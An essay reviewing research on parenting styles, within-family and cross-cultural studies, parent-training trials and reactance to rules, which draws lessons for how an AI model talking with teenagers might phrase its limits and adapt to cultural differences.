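Differences between identical twins provide a better test, since neither genes nor family income can explain them. In 2004 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues interviewed the mothers of 565 pairs of identical five-year-olds about each child. Within a pair, the twin whose mother expressed more hostility and less warmth had more behavior problems. Something else, such as an early illness, could have made one twin harder to like. But shared genes can't fully explain the link between parenting and behavior, at least for hostility and warmth.

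### Change within one family

Most of the evidence so far compares different families. Parents and the people who write advice for them want to know what will happen if a particular family changes, and the effect of that change can be the opposite of what comparisons between families suggest.

Suppose the parents in one home have two rules and their son skips six lessons a term, while the parents in another have eight rules and their daughter skips one. Across the two homes, more rules go with less truancy. But if the son's parents add rules when his truancy gets worse and drop them when it improves, the terms with more rules in that home are also the terms with more truancy. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* notes that the usual longitudinal models mix differences between families with changes within a family.

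To separate them, researchers question the same families repeatedly and subtract each family's own average from its scores. They then fit an equation such as

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·x(t−1)

where x is how far the parenting was above or below that family's usual level, and y is the same for the child's behavior. If b is close to zero, unusual parenting at one time isn't followed by unusual behavior at the next. A second equation swaps x and y to test the child's effect on the parent. The full method is called a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model.

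The results offer little evidence that monitoring reduces adolescents' problems. Keijsers (2016), in *Parental monitoring and adolescent problem behaviors*, found that the usual link between monitoring and delinquency disappeared within families, while the link between disclosure and delinquency remained. *Within-family linkages between parental monitoring and adolescents externalizing problems with autonomy support* (2023) followed 497 Dutch adolescents through six yearly surveys and found that more monitoring than usual did not predict fewer problems a year later, whether or not the parents supported their children's autonomy. More problems than usual predicted less control by mothers the next year, possibly because some of them had given up. The pattern may also depend on a family's circumstances. Rekker, Keijsers and colleagues (2017), in *The interplay of parental monitoring and socioeconomic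 status in predicting minor delinquency*, found that poorer adolescents committed more offenses in periods when their parents were more controlling. They suggest that these parents may become overcontrolling when a child misbehaves.

The evidence that parental support improves outcomes is not much stronger. *Testing transactional processes between parental support and adolescent depressive symptoms* (Boele, Nelemans and colleagues, 2022) applied the same model to five datasets, with gaps between surveys ranging from one day to two years. A rise in support did not predict fewer depressive symptoms later in any of the planned analyses. Instead, a rise in symptoms predicted a fall in perceived support, with standardized coefficients of about −0.06 after two weeks and −0.3 after three months. The results depended on the length of the gap. The effect of symptoms on support was no longer significant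 when the researchers reanalyzed the two-weekly data at three-month intervals, and support did predict slightly fewer symptoms two years later in an exploratory analysis of the yearly data.

Diary studies come closer to everyday life. In one Dutch project, 159 adolescents with an average age of 13 rated their mood and their parents' behavior every day for 100 days. *The direction of effects between parenting and adolescent affective well-being* (Boele, Bülow and colleagues, 2023) used these diaries to estimate separately for each family whether parenting predicted the next day's mood, mood predicted the next day's parenting, or both.

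| Parenting and mood | Both directions | Parent to child only | Child to parent only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and good mood | 55% | 19% | 10% | 16% |
| Psychological control and good mood | 23% | 34% | 15% | 27% |
| Behavioural control and bad mood | 18% | 43% | 11% | 28% |
| Autonomy support and bad mood | 11% | 15% | 13% | 60% |

The average effects were tiny. When behavioural control was one standard deviation higher than usual, bad mood the next day was 0.05 standard deviations higher. Further analysis suggested that the effect came from days when parents were strict, rather than from days when they kept track of the child. This is weak evidence against strictness, because a curfew can keep a 13-year-old safe even if it annoys her the next day.

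Same-day links are far more uniform. *Universal ingredients to parenting teens* (Bülow, Neubauer and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the same 159 families, warmth and autonomy support were associated with better mood in 91% to 98% of families, depending on the measure. Only one of the 636 estimates was significant in the opposite direction, although more than half were not significant in either direction. Same-day links can't show who influenced whom, because a teenager who is already cheerful may find her father warmer.

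Studies that look at shorter intervals link adolescents' behavior more to harshness and warmth than to rules. In *Parenting in Moments*, adolescents reported on their parents and themselves several times over a period of days. They reported more externalizing problems after moments when parenting was unusually negative or unusually low in warmth, but structure didn't predict their later behavior. A diary study of 86 adolescents, described in *Honoring the Work of Robert McMahon*, also linked warmth and non-harsh discipline to less callousness on later days, but most participants were middle class and few misbehaved much.

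These results are weaker evidence against an effect of parenting than they look. When researchers subtract a family's average, they also subtract whatever the parents have done steadily for 14 years. If a mother has always kept the same curfew, her data can't help show whether curfews work. A year between measurements may also be too long to catch an effect that takes days or weeks, which *Unraveling the Bidirectional Associations between Parental Knowledge and Children's Externalizing Behavior* offers as one explanation for its null result in the average family.

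### Trials of parent training

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. If researchers use a lottery to decide which parents take a parenting course, the children in the two groups should have similar temperaments and genes, so a later difference between the groups must come from the course.

The German review *Elternverhalten als Schutzfaktor gegen aggressives und oppositionelles Verhalten der Kinder* compares these trials with ordinary longitudinal studies, drawing mostly on meta-analyses. In the longitudinal studies, parents' behavior at the start explained less than 0.5% of the variation in how children's externalizing problems later changed. In the trials, taking part in training explained about 4%, mostly through changes in the parents' behavior. When children began with serious problems and their parents struggled to manage them, training could explain about 40% of the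 variation in problems afterward.

The 4% is equivalent to a correlation of 0.2, its square root. If the two groups are equal in size and their scores are bell-shaped, that is a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. About 66 of every 100 children whose parents took the course would then improve more than the typical child whose parents did not, compared with 50 if the course had no effect.

The contrast between 0.5% and 4% makes sense if parenting has most of its effect early and then maintains it. After a decade of consistent parenting, another year would probably produce little new change. The review therefore advises parents who are already warm and consistent to carry on even if they see no new benefit.

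Rubina Kauser's trial in Pakistan is unusually relevant because its course specifically promoted authoritative parenting. She screened 1,140 students aged 11 to 17 and recruited 110 parents of those with elevated delinquency. She randomly assigned them to seven training sessions or a control group. The trained parents became more authoritative and their children less delinquent, while the control group did not change significantly in either respect. The increase in authoritative parenting statistically explained the fall in delinquency. However, the people who rate the children can bias a trial like this.

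But the parents supplied both ratings. They had just attended seven sessions on how a good parent behaves, they knew the purpose of the course, and some may have wanted it to have worked. Parents who felt more confident could also have started to judge the same behavior, such as slamming a door, less harshly. Kauser's result is encouraging, but it would be much stronger if teachers or the teenagers had rated the delinquency after the course.

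Other trials suggest that parents' optimism explains only part of such results. In 2012 Mairéad Furlong and colleagues reviewed 13 trials of group courses for parents of children aged 3 to 12 with conduct problems. The children improved by 0.53 standard deviations according to their parents, and by 0.44 according to independent assessors. The second figure is less precise but still well above zero.

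*AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance and Child Development* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial now under way in rural China. The researchers assigned 78 primary-school classes to one of three groups, in which parents received a printed guidebook, an AI chatbot that gives advice based on the same material, or nothing. The main sample has about 2,500 children aged roughly 10 to 12. The children report on their own mental health and on how their parents treat them, and the local education bureau supplies their test scores, so the main outcomes don't rely on parents' reports. The researchers expect to finish their report in January 2027.

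### Are there really four styles?

Even if training works, parents may not fall into four types. The Flemish cluster analysis in the first section found no permissive group, while the German analysis found a large one. *Parenting and Trajectories of Children's Maladaptive Behaviors* did find the four expected groups when it sorted parents by how their monitoring, praise and consistency developed over 12 years. But parenting within those groups changed as the children grew up. Monitoring fell in authoritative homes and fell faster in authoritarian ones.

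Finding four groups also doesn't show that a parenting style has effects beyond those of the behaviours that make it up. Baumrind believed it does, writing that types are "more than and different from the sum of" their parts (quoted in Kauser). Pinquart's school results allow a rough check. Warmth correlated with achievement at 0.14 and behavioural control at 0.11. If the two are unrelated and their effects simply add up, a score combining them should correlate with achievement at (0.14 + 0.11)/√2, or about 0.18. Authoritative parenting correlated at 0.17, so there is no sign that the combination adds anything extra. The check is crude because studies measure the style in several ways, but it supports treating a style as a convenient name for several behaviours.

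Parents and children also disagree about how the parents behave. In the Dutch diary project, parents' and children's average ratings of parental warmth correlated at only 0.41, and their ratings of autonomy support at 0.34. If researchers split families at the median for warmth, about 63 of every 100 families would fall in the same half on both ratings, compared with 50 by chance. From day to day, the correlations were 0.23 for warmth and 0.10 for autonomy support. Parents tend to give the more flattering account. In *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support*, 310 Chinese adolescents reported more psychological control and less autonomy support than their parents did, and the gap was wider for boys.

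Bülow and colleagues found that teenagers' moods followed their own view of the parenting more closely than their parents' view, as we would expect if a reason helps only when the child hears it as a reason. But the teenagers reported both their moods and their view of the parenting, and that alone would strengthen the link. A company that rates its assistant's refusals as warm is in much the same position as the parents, so it should ask teenagers how the refusals seem to them.

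### Which behaviors have causal support

Parent training teaches several things at once, so a successful trial doesn't show which of them worked. For example, an early program that Robert McMahon and Rex Forehand published in 1981 addressed both warmth and discipline. To estimate the effect of each component, researchers compare programs that include it with programs that don't.

In 2019, Patty Leijten and colleagues compared more than 150 randomized trials of programs for young children's disruptive behavior. Programs had larger effects if they taught parents to praise good behavior or to use natural or logical consequences, which follow from the act itself. For example, a boy who leaves his bicycle out in the rain has to clean off the rust. Teaching parents to build a closer relationship with their child was associated with larger effects among families already in treatment, but not in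 prevention programs. In 2008, Jennifer Kaminski and colleagues compared 77 evaluations and also found larger effects for programs that taught consistency, positive interaction and time-outs.

The programs in these comparisons differed in other ways too, and researchers didn't randomly assign their components. Because most of the children were well under 12, the case for using praise and calm, predictable consequences is good for a six-year-old but somewhat speculative for a 15-year-old.

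The case against harshness draws on more kinds of evidence than the case for any other practice discussed here, including studies of identical twins, repeated reports from the same adolescents, and trials in which parents became less harsh as their children improved. Warmth has similar but slightly weaker support. Monitoring has the least support and is hard to test. *But I Trust My Teen* studied a program meant to increase monitoring, but teenagers whose parents took part reported slightly less of it over time. The evidence here for giving reasons and offering choices comes mainly from diaries and surveys, which can't establish cause.

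An assistant can't raise a child, but it can copy some of these behaviors. It can tell a 14-year-old exactly what is good about her draft, decline to write the rest without making her feel stupid for asking, and respond the same way if she asks again the next day.

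## Does the pattern hold across cultures?

Most research on parenting styles comes from North America and Europe. If children elsewhere responded differently to warmth and limits, an assistant designed around that research would suit only some of its users. Studies from dozens of countries now suggest this problem is smaller than many psychologists expected. Researchers have linked authoritative parenting to at least one better outcome in every region they have compared, and have linked authoritarian parenting to better outcomes in none. Cultures seem to differ more in whether children benefit when parents push them to be independent.

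### Sixteen groups of American students

Baumrind's first families were mostly white and middle class, so her results might have reflected money or local custom. Steinberg, Mounts and colleagues (1991) tested this in *Authoritative Parenting and Adolescent Adjustment Across Varied Ecological Niches*, a study of about 10,000 American high-school students. They sorted the students into 16 groups by ethnicity, social class and family structure. Within each group, they compared students from authoritative homes with the rest on school performance, self-reliance, psychological distress and delinquency. A middle-class student with two parents at home was therefore compared only with students in similar circumstances, so the effects of family income were less likely to be mistaken for effects of parenting.

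Authoritative parenting was associated with less distress and delinquency to about the same degree in every ethnic group. Its link with school performance was weaker among African American and Asian American students than among white students.

Pinquart and Kauser (2018) later found part of the same pattern in a much larger body of research. *Do the Associations of Parenting Styles With Behavior Problems and Academic Achievement Vary by Culture?* combines 428 studies of about 347,000 young people, whose average age was 13. The full tables are in Kauser's doctoral thesis. These are the correlations for families living in western countries, with an asterisk where the figure is not distinguishable from zero:

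| Family background | Authoritative and externalizing problems | Authoritative and achievement | Authoritarian and externalizing problems | Authoritarian and achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | −0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| African | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.05* | −0.05* |
| Hispanic | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.01* |
| Asian | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

Authoritative parenting is more strongly linked to achievement in white families than in Asian families. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but it would be hard to notice in a classroom. If researchers split students at the median on both measures, about 56 of every 100 white students with more authoritative parents would be in the upper half for achievement, compared with about 53 of every 100 Asian students with such parents.

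Authoritarian parenting had no clear link with any outcome in families of African background. Pinquart and Kauser call it "tolerable" there but don't recommend it, because authoritative parenting was linked to better outcomes in the same families.

### Strictness as care

The psychologist Ruth Chao had offered an explanation for the Asian results in 1994, arguing that Baumrind's categories carry Western assumptions about what strictness means. European-American families tend to associate strict control with hostility and rejection. In Chinese families, Chao argued, it can be a sign of concern and involvement, and part of what she called "training". Warmth may also consist of steady help and support more than praise and hugs. A mother who sits with her son every evening until he finishes his mathematics, but never says "well done", might score low on warmth on an American questionnaire even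 if her neighbors consider her devoted.

If Chao is right, many parents whom researchers label authoritarian in Chinese samples are warm, and the label should predict few problems. The findings are mixed. In 1998, Leung, Lau and Lam found that authoritative parenting was associated with better school performance in Australia and the United States but not in Hong Kong. In 1997, Chen, Dong and Zhou found the usual pattern in Beijing, where students with authoritative parents did better and those with authoritarian parents did worse.

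The combined results mostly count against Chao on authoritarian parenting. In the table above, authoritarian parenting correlates most strongly with externalizing problems among Asian families, although the differences between the four groups could be due to chance. Chao's account does fit the weak link between authoritative parenting and school achievement in those families. But another possible explanation, which Pinquart and Kauser also mention, is that Asian American students tend to get better grades than other groups. If most students in a group already get high grades, the small variation in grades would weaken any correlation with parenting.

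### Results from ten regions

Pinquart and Kauser found that the link between authoritative parenting and schoolwork was about the same in East Asia (0.14) as in North America (0.15). If East Asian traditions made authoritative parenting less useful for schoolwork, the link should be at least as weak in East Asia as among Asian families in the West. The weaker result among those families may therefore have more to do with being a minority in a western school system, or with the grades themselves, than with East Asian culture.

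| Region | Authoritative and externalizing problems | Authoritative and achievement | Authoritarian and externalizing problems | Authoritarian and achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Western Europe | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Eastern Europe and Russia | −0.12* | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Latin America | −0.11* | no studies | 0.12 | no studies |
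| East Asia | −0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| South Asia | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| South-East Asia | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.07* |
| Arab-Muslim countries | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.08* | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Australia and New Zealand | −0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.01* |

Every correlation for authoritative parenting is favorable. The link with achievement is stronger in South Asia, the Arab-Muslim countries and sub-Saharan Africa than in North America, the opposite of what we would expect if the style suited only Western children.

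Some of these figures rest on very few results. The −0.35 for Australia and New Zealand comes from three, while the North American figure comes from 140. More than a third of the studies took place in the United States, and most of the non-Western studies took place in cities, where parents may have absorbed Western ideas about childrearing. Results from a farming village in Pakistan could be quite different from results from Lahore.

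Pinquart and Kauser also estimated the average correlations after adjusting for studies that seemed to be missing, perhaps because nobody had published them. The correlation between authoritative parenting and achievement rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21, while the correlation between authoritarian parenting and externalizing problems fell from 0.16 to 0.10.

The links between permissive parenting and children's problems varied most by region. Permissive parenting was associated with fewer internalizing problems, such as anxiety and depression, in Latin America (−0.19) and very slightly fewer in Western Europe (−0.05), but with more in South-East Asia (0.15). This may be one reason why Spanish researchers have viewed indulgent parenting more favorably than American researchers have. Feng, Yang and Cui (2024), in *Indulgent Parenting and Adolescents' Maladjustments*, also found that the link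 between indulgence and teenagers' problems differed between the United States and China. Across all regions, permissive parenting had an average link of 0.08 with externalizing problems, but this disappeared once Pinquart and Kauser adjusted for missing studies.

In introducing their 2026 study of Germany and Spain, García-Perales and colleagues write instead that whether a parenting style goes with better or worse outcomes varies substantially between cultures, and that strict control may go with good outcomes where families see it as protection. The first point is fair for permissive parenting. No regional average links authoritarian parenting to a good outcome, though some individual studies do.

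### Do children mind less when everyone does it?

Chao's argument fits the broader cultural normativeness hypothesis, that children judge their parents' behavior by what is usual around them. A boy whose friends all get slapped for talking back may see a slap as ordinary discipline. If he is the only one in his class who gets slapped, he may take it as a sign that his parents dislike him. A slap should therefore do less harm where slapping is common.

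*Harsh Physical Discipline and Externalizing Behaviors in Children* describes an early study by Deater-Deckard and colleagues in which physical discipline was associated with more aggression at school among European-American children but less among African American children. In 2005, Jennifer Lansford and colleagues compared several countries and found that physical punishment was less strongly linked to children's problems where it was more common.

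The larger body of evidence gives the hypothesis less support. Across 971 studies, harsh parenting, such as yelling and spanking, was associated with more emotional and behavior problems in every region studied, and in every ethnic group compared within Western countries. Harsh parenting predicted later changes in children's problems equally well regardless of how much people in a country approved of physical punishment. But when children misbehaved, parents' harshness increased more in countries where people approve of physical punishment.

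Studies that used the same methods in several places also support the pattern. Di Giunta and colleagues followed families in twelve cultural groups. *Parenting practices and child irritability across diverse racial–ethnic backgrounds* reports that harsh parenting at ages 13 and 14 was associated with irritability at 14 in every group.

Lansford, Godwin and colleagues (2018) tested the normativeness hypothesis directly in *Longitudinal associations between parenting and youth adjustment in twelve cultural groups*. They found eight cases in which the link between a parenting behavior and the child's adjustment depended on how common the behavior was in the child's culture. In seven of them, the link was stronger where the behavior was more common, which fits the hypothesis for helpful behaviors such as affection but is the opposite of what it predicts for harmful ones.

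Countries also differ in how much they value family loyalty over independence, and psychologists have expected authoritarian parenting to do less harm where loyalty is valued more. Pinquart and Kauser tested this using Geert Hofstede's national individualism scores, which run from roughly 0 to 100. For each point lower on individualism, the correlation between authoritarian parenting and externalizing problems was 0.0008 higher. A country 50 points below another would therefore have a correlation about 0.04 higher, which is a tiny difference in the opposite direction from what psychologists expected.

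It would be a mistake to conclude that strictness hurts more in such countries. A correlation depends on how much parents differ from one another, as well as on what their behavior does. Suppose that each extra unit of harshness adds 0.2 points to a child's problem score everywhere, and that all other influences have a standard deviation of 1 point. If harshness has a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

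r = 0.2s / √(0.04s² + 1)

In a country where harshness varies widely, with s = 1, r is about 0.20. In a country where nearly all parents are mild and s = 0.5, r is about 0.10, even though harshness has the same effect on a child in both countries. Pinquart and Kauser suggest that something like this explains their result, because severe authoritarian parenting is rarer in individualist countries.

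The same arithmetic makes the normativeness hypothesis hard to test with correlations, because parents usually differ more in how much they use a practice as it becomes more accepted. A fair test would compare, across cultures, how much children's problems change for each unit of harshness. The evidence so far can't rule out that cultural acceptance slightly reduces the harm of harsh parenting, but it doesn't support the idea that acceptance eliminates it.

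Custom helps explain why parents are harsh. In *The changing landscape of discipline in Egypt*, parents who thought harsh discipline was more common in their culture used more of it themselves. Perceived norms explained 2.7% of the variation between parents, compared with 14.3% for memories of how their own parents had disciplined them. The researchers added norms to the analysis last, so the 2.7% includes only variation that the earlier factors had left unexplained. *Associations among hair cortisol-to-DHEA ratio, psychological capital, harsh parenting, and internalizing problems* notes that harsh parenting is also seen as more normal in China than in the West. Neither finding is a good reason for an assistant to be harsh with Egyptian or Chinese teenagers.

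### Independence and reasons of one's own

Autonomy support looks like the most Western part of authoritative parenting, and some psychologists have doubted that it helps children in families that expect obedience. Pinquart and Nguyen (2026) examined the question in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support*, which combines 404 studies from 53 countries, covering about 267,000 young people.

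Researchers have distinguished promoting independence from promoting "volitional functioning". Promoting independence means encouraging a child to think, decide and solve problems without help. Promoting volitional functioning means helping a child to act for reasons she endorses, whether or not she reaches them alone. Suppose a 15-year-old has to choose her school subjects. A father who promotes independence tells her to make up her own mind, while one who promotes volitional functioning asks what she cares about and takes the answer seriously. She may then follow her grandfather's advice because she trusts him, and she would still be acting for her own reasons.

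| What parents promote | Internalizing problems | Externalizing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Acting on reasons the child endorses | −0.22 | −0.18 |

Promoting independence and endorsed reasons were both linked to fewer problems, but the link was stronger for endorsed reasons and seemed more consistent across countries. Pinquart and Nguyen compared countries on "power distance", Hofstede's measure of how far people accept unequal power in families and organizations. Where power distance was higher, promoting independence had a weaker link with internalizing problems, while the link for endorsed reasons did not change. The gap between the two correlations widened by about 0.03 for every ten points of power distance. Pinquart and Nguyen suggest that children in more hierarchical families may take a push toward independence as a lack of interest in them.

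This result is plausible but not firm. It was the only significant result among four similar tests, and the equivalent test for externalizing problems found nothing reliable. Questionnaires for the two kinds of support overlap a good deal, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, and Pinquart and Nguyen could classify only about 60% of the studies. Direct comparisons between two countries are also inconsistent. One study found that autonomy support was more strongly linked to well-being in the United States than in China, but a later study using the same scale found similar links in both.

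Pinquart and Nguyen also examined where the variation in results came from. For internalizing problems, about 70% was between studies within the same country, 22% was within single studies, and only 8% was between countries. Differences between regions of the world added nothing. Studies within a country differ in their methods and the children's ages as well as in culture, so values don't explain all of the 70%. Still, knowing which country a teenager lives in helps very little in predicting how strongly autonomy support is associated with her well-being.

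### What an assistant could keep the same

Two features seem safe to keep the same for users everywhere. An assistant should never humiliate a young person, because harsh parenting is associated with more problems in every region studied, including those where adults approve of it. It should also give reasons for its limits and take the user's own reasons seriously, since the link between this kind of support and fewer problems seems to vary little with culture. These findings are about parents, and most are correlational, but acting on them seems unlikely to leave teenagers worse off in any country.

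The assistant can still explain its limits differently in different cultures. Kauser's parenting course in Lahore, which trained parents to be more authoritative, is a good model. The trainer spoke Urdu and Punjabi, used examples from religious scripture to argue against physical punishment, and discussed supervision as part of close family ties. The advice would have been familiar in California, but the trainer supported it with arguments that parents in Lahore already respected.

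An assistant should probably vary how much independence it encourages. Suppose a 16-year-old writes that her parents want her to study medicine and she would rather study design. An assistant trained mostly on American advice might tell her that it is her life and her decision. If she has said that her family makes such choices together, it would do better to help her plan what to say to them, and perhaps to ask whether an aunt or a teacher might speak up for her. It can ask whether she wants to obey or rebel instead of assuming either.

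Deference to elders varies similarly. Telling a grandfather flatly that he is wrong may be acceptable in one teenager's family and a serious insult in another's. When an assistant helps a teenager write such a message, it can adapt the tone to the family without pretending that the grandfather is right.

Which topics to allow is the hardest question to settle, because studies of parenting styles contain almost nothing about which subjects a 14-year-old should be able to discuss. Local limits apply even to researchers. When Kauser measured delinquency in Pakistan, she had to drop two questions about sexual behavior because the school authorities had reservations. A company that allowed every subject everywhere would offend many families, but one that applied the strictest local rules everywhere would prevent a girl in Sweden from asking about contraception.

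### Who should decide the part that varies?

Giving each country its own settings is simple but works poorly for anything except legal requirements. Country explained only 8% of the variation in Pinquart and Nguyen's main analysis. Pinquart and Nguyen also cite a cross-national study by Lansford and colleagues, which found that individualist and collectivist values vary more within countries than between them. A national default would treat a secular family in Cairo and a devout one next door as though they wanted the same thing. It would also fit the children of immigrants poorly.

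Parents know much more about their own family than a government or a company does, so they have a good claim to decide how an assistant handles independence, deference and many topics. But children don't always share their parents' values. *The Relationship between Parenting Behaviors and Adolescent Well-Being* (Yang, Gai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 644 pairs of parents and adolescents and found that the link between parenting and well-being depended on how closely parent and child agreed in their cultural outlook. A setting that suits a traditional father may suit his daughter much less. Some parents are also the reason their child needs help, and a father who hits his son should not be able to stop an assistant from telling the boy where to get it.

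Governments can claim to speak for a whole society, and a company has to obey the law where it operates. But a majority can use such laws against minorities, for example by stopping gay teenagers from learning that other people are like them. If an assistant declines to answer a question only because of a local law, it should say so, so the teenager doesn't conclude the question was shameful.

A reasonable division would make the company responsible for the constant features. It should publish them and let no one, including parents and governments, switch them off. The same should apply to help for a young person in danger. Parents could then adjust topics and the degree of independence within a range that narrows as the child gets older. Within that range, the assistant should go by what a teenager says about her own life, since she is the only person in the conversation who knows, for example,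 whether her grandmother's opinion is a burden or a comfort.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the company still sets the outer limits, and the largest AI companies are mostly in the United States and China. Asking parents and teenagers in many countries to review those limits before release would help, particularly if the company had to publish their objections and its replies.

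## Why do some limits get accepted and others resisted?

Trials of parent training show that parents can change how their children behave, but not why the change happens. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. Depending on which is right, the person setting a limit may need careful wording, consistency, a recognized right to decide, or a continuing relationship with the child.

### The same rules in different words

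In 1984 Richard Koestner, Richard Ryan, Frank Bernieri and Kathleen Holt asked 44 first- and second-grade children to paint. One group heard no rules about tidiness. The other two heard the same rules in different words. The rules included keeping the paint on the smaller sheet of paper and cleaning the brush before changing colors.

In the controlling version, the adult told the children what they had to do and asked them to be good and not make a mess. In the informational version, the adult said that slopping paint around can be fun but that the materials had to stay nice for the other children who would use them.

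Afterwards the experimenters gave the children free time and measured how long they chose to keep painting. Children who had heard the controlling version painted for less time and enjoyed it less, and judges rated their pictures as less creative. Children who had heard the informational version were about as keen to paint as those who had heard no rules at all, so the rules themselves seemed to do little to reduce the children's interest.

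With about 15 children in each group, though, a difference had to reach roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate negative effect of having any rules. The informational version also added both sympathy for the child's wishes and a reason for the rule, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Finally, being neat with a paintbrush is a milder demand than coming home at ten.

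The person setting the limit needs only careful wording to apply this explanation. It is also among the easiest to apply outside the family, because the children heard the rules from an experimenter.

### Clear rules and a say in them

The painting experiment came out of self-determination theory, which Ryan developed with Edward Deci. According to the theory, people do well when they can satisfy three needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (being close to others). Structure mainly serves competence, and autonomy support serves autonomy, so the theory treats them as separate things that a parent can combine.

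Brian Barber and his colleagues argued that limits help because children need regulation as well as autonomy. Grolnick and Pomerantz object that a need to be regulated seems to contradict the need for autonomy, and that a need for competence explains the same facts better. They think limits help because a child learns from them what counts as doing well, what will happen if she doesn't, and how she is getting on. She would learn none of this from a rule that changed with her parent's mood, however strict the rule was.

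If structure and autonomy support are separate, the clarity of a family's rules shouldn't predict how the parents impose them. Grolnick, Raftery-Helmer and colleagues (2014) tested this with sixth-graders and their parents in *Parental Provision of Structure*. They scored four components of structure and four of autonomy support in three areas: homework, household responsibilities and unsupervised time. The two combined scores were independent.

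Grolnick and colleagues found that parents provided the most structure and the least autonomy support for unsupervised time, perhaps because it worried parents most. In that area, structure was associated with several measures of competence. For homework and responsibilities, the links were more often with autonomy support. Whether structure or autonomy support matters more may therefore depend on what the rule is about.

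Structure also predicted later changes in how children did at school. *Parental provision of academic structure and the transition to middle school* used interviews with 160 sixth-graders to score how much structure their parents provided for schoolwork. Children with more structure felt more competent in seventh grade, were more interested and engaged, and got better English grades, even after adjusting for the same measures a year earlier. That adjustment makes it less likely that good students simply had more organized parents to begin with, though other differences between the families could still have played a part.

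Structure works this way only if whoever sets the limit is consistent and states the expectation before the child can break it.

### Pressure and defiance

Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who lose a freedom, or think they are about to, feel an unpleasant urge to regain it. He called this reactance. It can lead a teenager to do something forbidden even if she had little interest in it before.

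In Brehm's theory, losing a freedom is enough to provoke reactance, so more rules should produce more of it. Self-determination theory attributes reactance to the pressure behind a rule, so the number of rules shouldn't matter much. *Rebels With a Cause?* (Van Petegem, Soenens and colleagues, 2015) compared the two theories in four studies with 1,472 young people in Belgium.

The first study surveyed 544 high-school students. Mothers' controlling style, such as being less friendly when the child disagreed, correlated with reactance at 0.43. Mothers' rule-setting did not reliably correlate with reactance. The study then estimated a chain in which controlling parenting leads to a feeling of pressure, pressure to reactance, and reactance to misbehavior. The standardized coefficients for mothers were 0.54, 0.59 and 0.51. Their product is about 0.16, so mothers' control would explain only a modest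 part of the misbehavior even if every step were causal.

The second study, of about 600 adolescents and their mothers, had less consistent results. When mothers described their own parenting, those who set more rules had children who felt slightly more pressured (0.16). The link disappeared when the adolescents described the parenting. Perhaps mothers count some things as ordinary rules that their children experience as pressure. Support for the claim that rules themselves provoke no resistance depends partly on who describes the parenting.

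The third study covered 43 boys in residential care for behavior problems. It found no sign that such boys need a moderate amount of pressure, which some psychologists had suggested, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

In the fourth study, researchers randomly assigned 289 adolescents aged 13 to 19 to read one of three short scenes. In each, a mother responds to bad grades by asking her child to study more. The adolescents rated how they would feel and act on scales from 1 to 5.

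| Mother's wording | Feeling pressured | Urge to defy | Intention to study more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 3.69 | 2.22 | 2.90 |
| Neutral | 2.83 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| Autonomy-supportive | 2.48 | 1.87 | 3.04 |

The wording had a large effect on how pressured the adolescents felt and a smaller one on their urge to defy her. It had no significant overall effect on whether they intended to study more. The autonomy-supportive version did no better than the neutral one at preventing defiance, so in this experiment avoiding threats and guilt mattered more than adding choices and sympathy.

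A larger British experiment found a clearer benefit from adding them. In *The Impacts of Motivational Framing of Technology Restrictions on Adolescent Concealment*, Weinstein and Przybylski (2019) recruited 1,000 people aged 14 and 15 and published their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants read one of four versions of a story in which a mother, worried about safety, restricts her child's use of a new phone app. In the first she threatens punishment, in the second she uses guilt, in the third she offers a choice and explains her reasons, and in the fourth she just states the restriction.

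Threats and guilt both increased reactance, while choices and reasons reduced it. The threatening and autonomy-supportive versions differed by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Participants who read the autonomy-supportive version also felt more trusted and were less inclined to hide their use of the app. Threats and guilt didn't significantly increase that inclination.

These effects are small, and Weinstein and Przybylski acknowledge that two other outcomes they had planned to test gave similar but sometimes non-significant results. The findings are still useful because adults can't help with a risk they don't know about.

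The effects also didn't depend on how the participants' own mothers usually behaved. This is mild evidence against Darling and Steinberg's idea that a parent's general style changes the effect of each practice. The evidence is only mild because the mother in the scene was fictional, and a teenager might interpret a threat differently when it comes from a mother who has been kind for 14 years.

Avoiding reactance also depends on wording. A limit-setter has to leave out threats, guilt and commands that sound like a show of power. But in both experiments, young people only imagined a mother's first response. Neither experiment shows what the young people would have done that evening, or what the mother should do if her child still says no.

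### Whose decision is it?

Careful wording may not be enough if the child thinks the subject is none of the adult's business. Judith Smetana, a psychologist at the University of Rochester, has spent decades studying which matters young people think adults may regulate. She works within social domain theory, which holds that children reason differently about different kinds of rules from an early age. Smetana (2015) describes four kinds of issue and reports that nearly all parents and adolescents agree on the broad division.

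| Kind of issue | What it covers | Example | May parents make rules about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Other people's welfare, rights and fairness | Stealing from a classmate | Yes |
| Conventional | Customs that could have been different | Table manners | Yes |
| Prudential | The child's own health and safety | Smoking | Yes |
| Personal | Body, privacy, taste and friends | Hairstyle | The young person should have some say |

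A parent and a child can agree on the categories and still argue, because they may put the same act in different ones. A father who forbids his daughter to see a friend with a fast car may think he is protecting her from a crash, while she may think he is choosing her friends. If they argue only about how strict he is, they will miss this disagreement.

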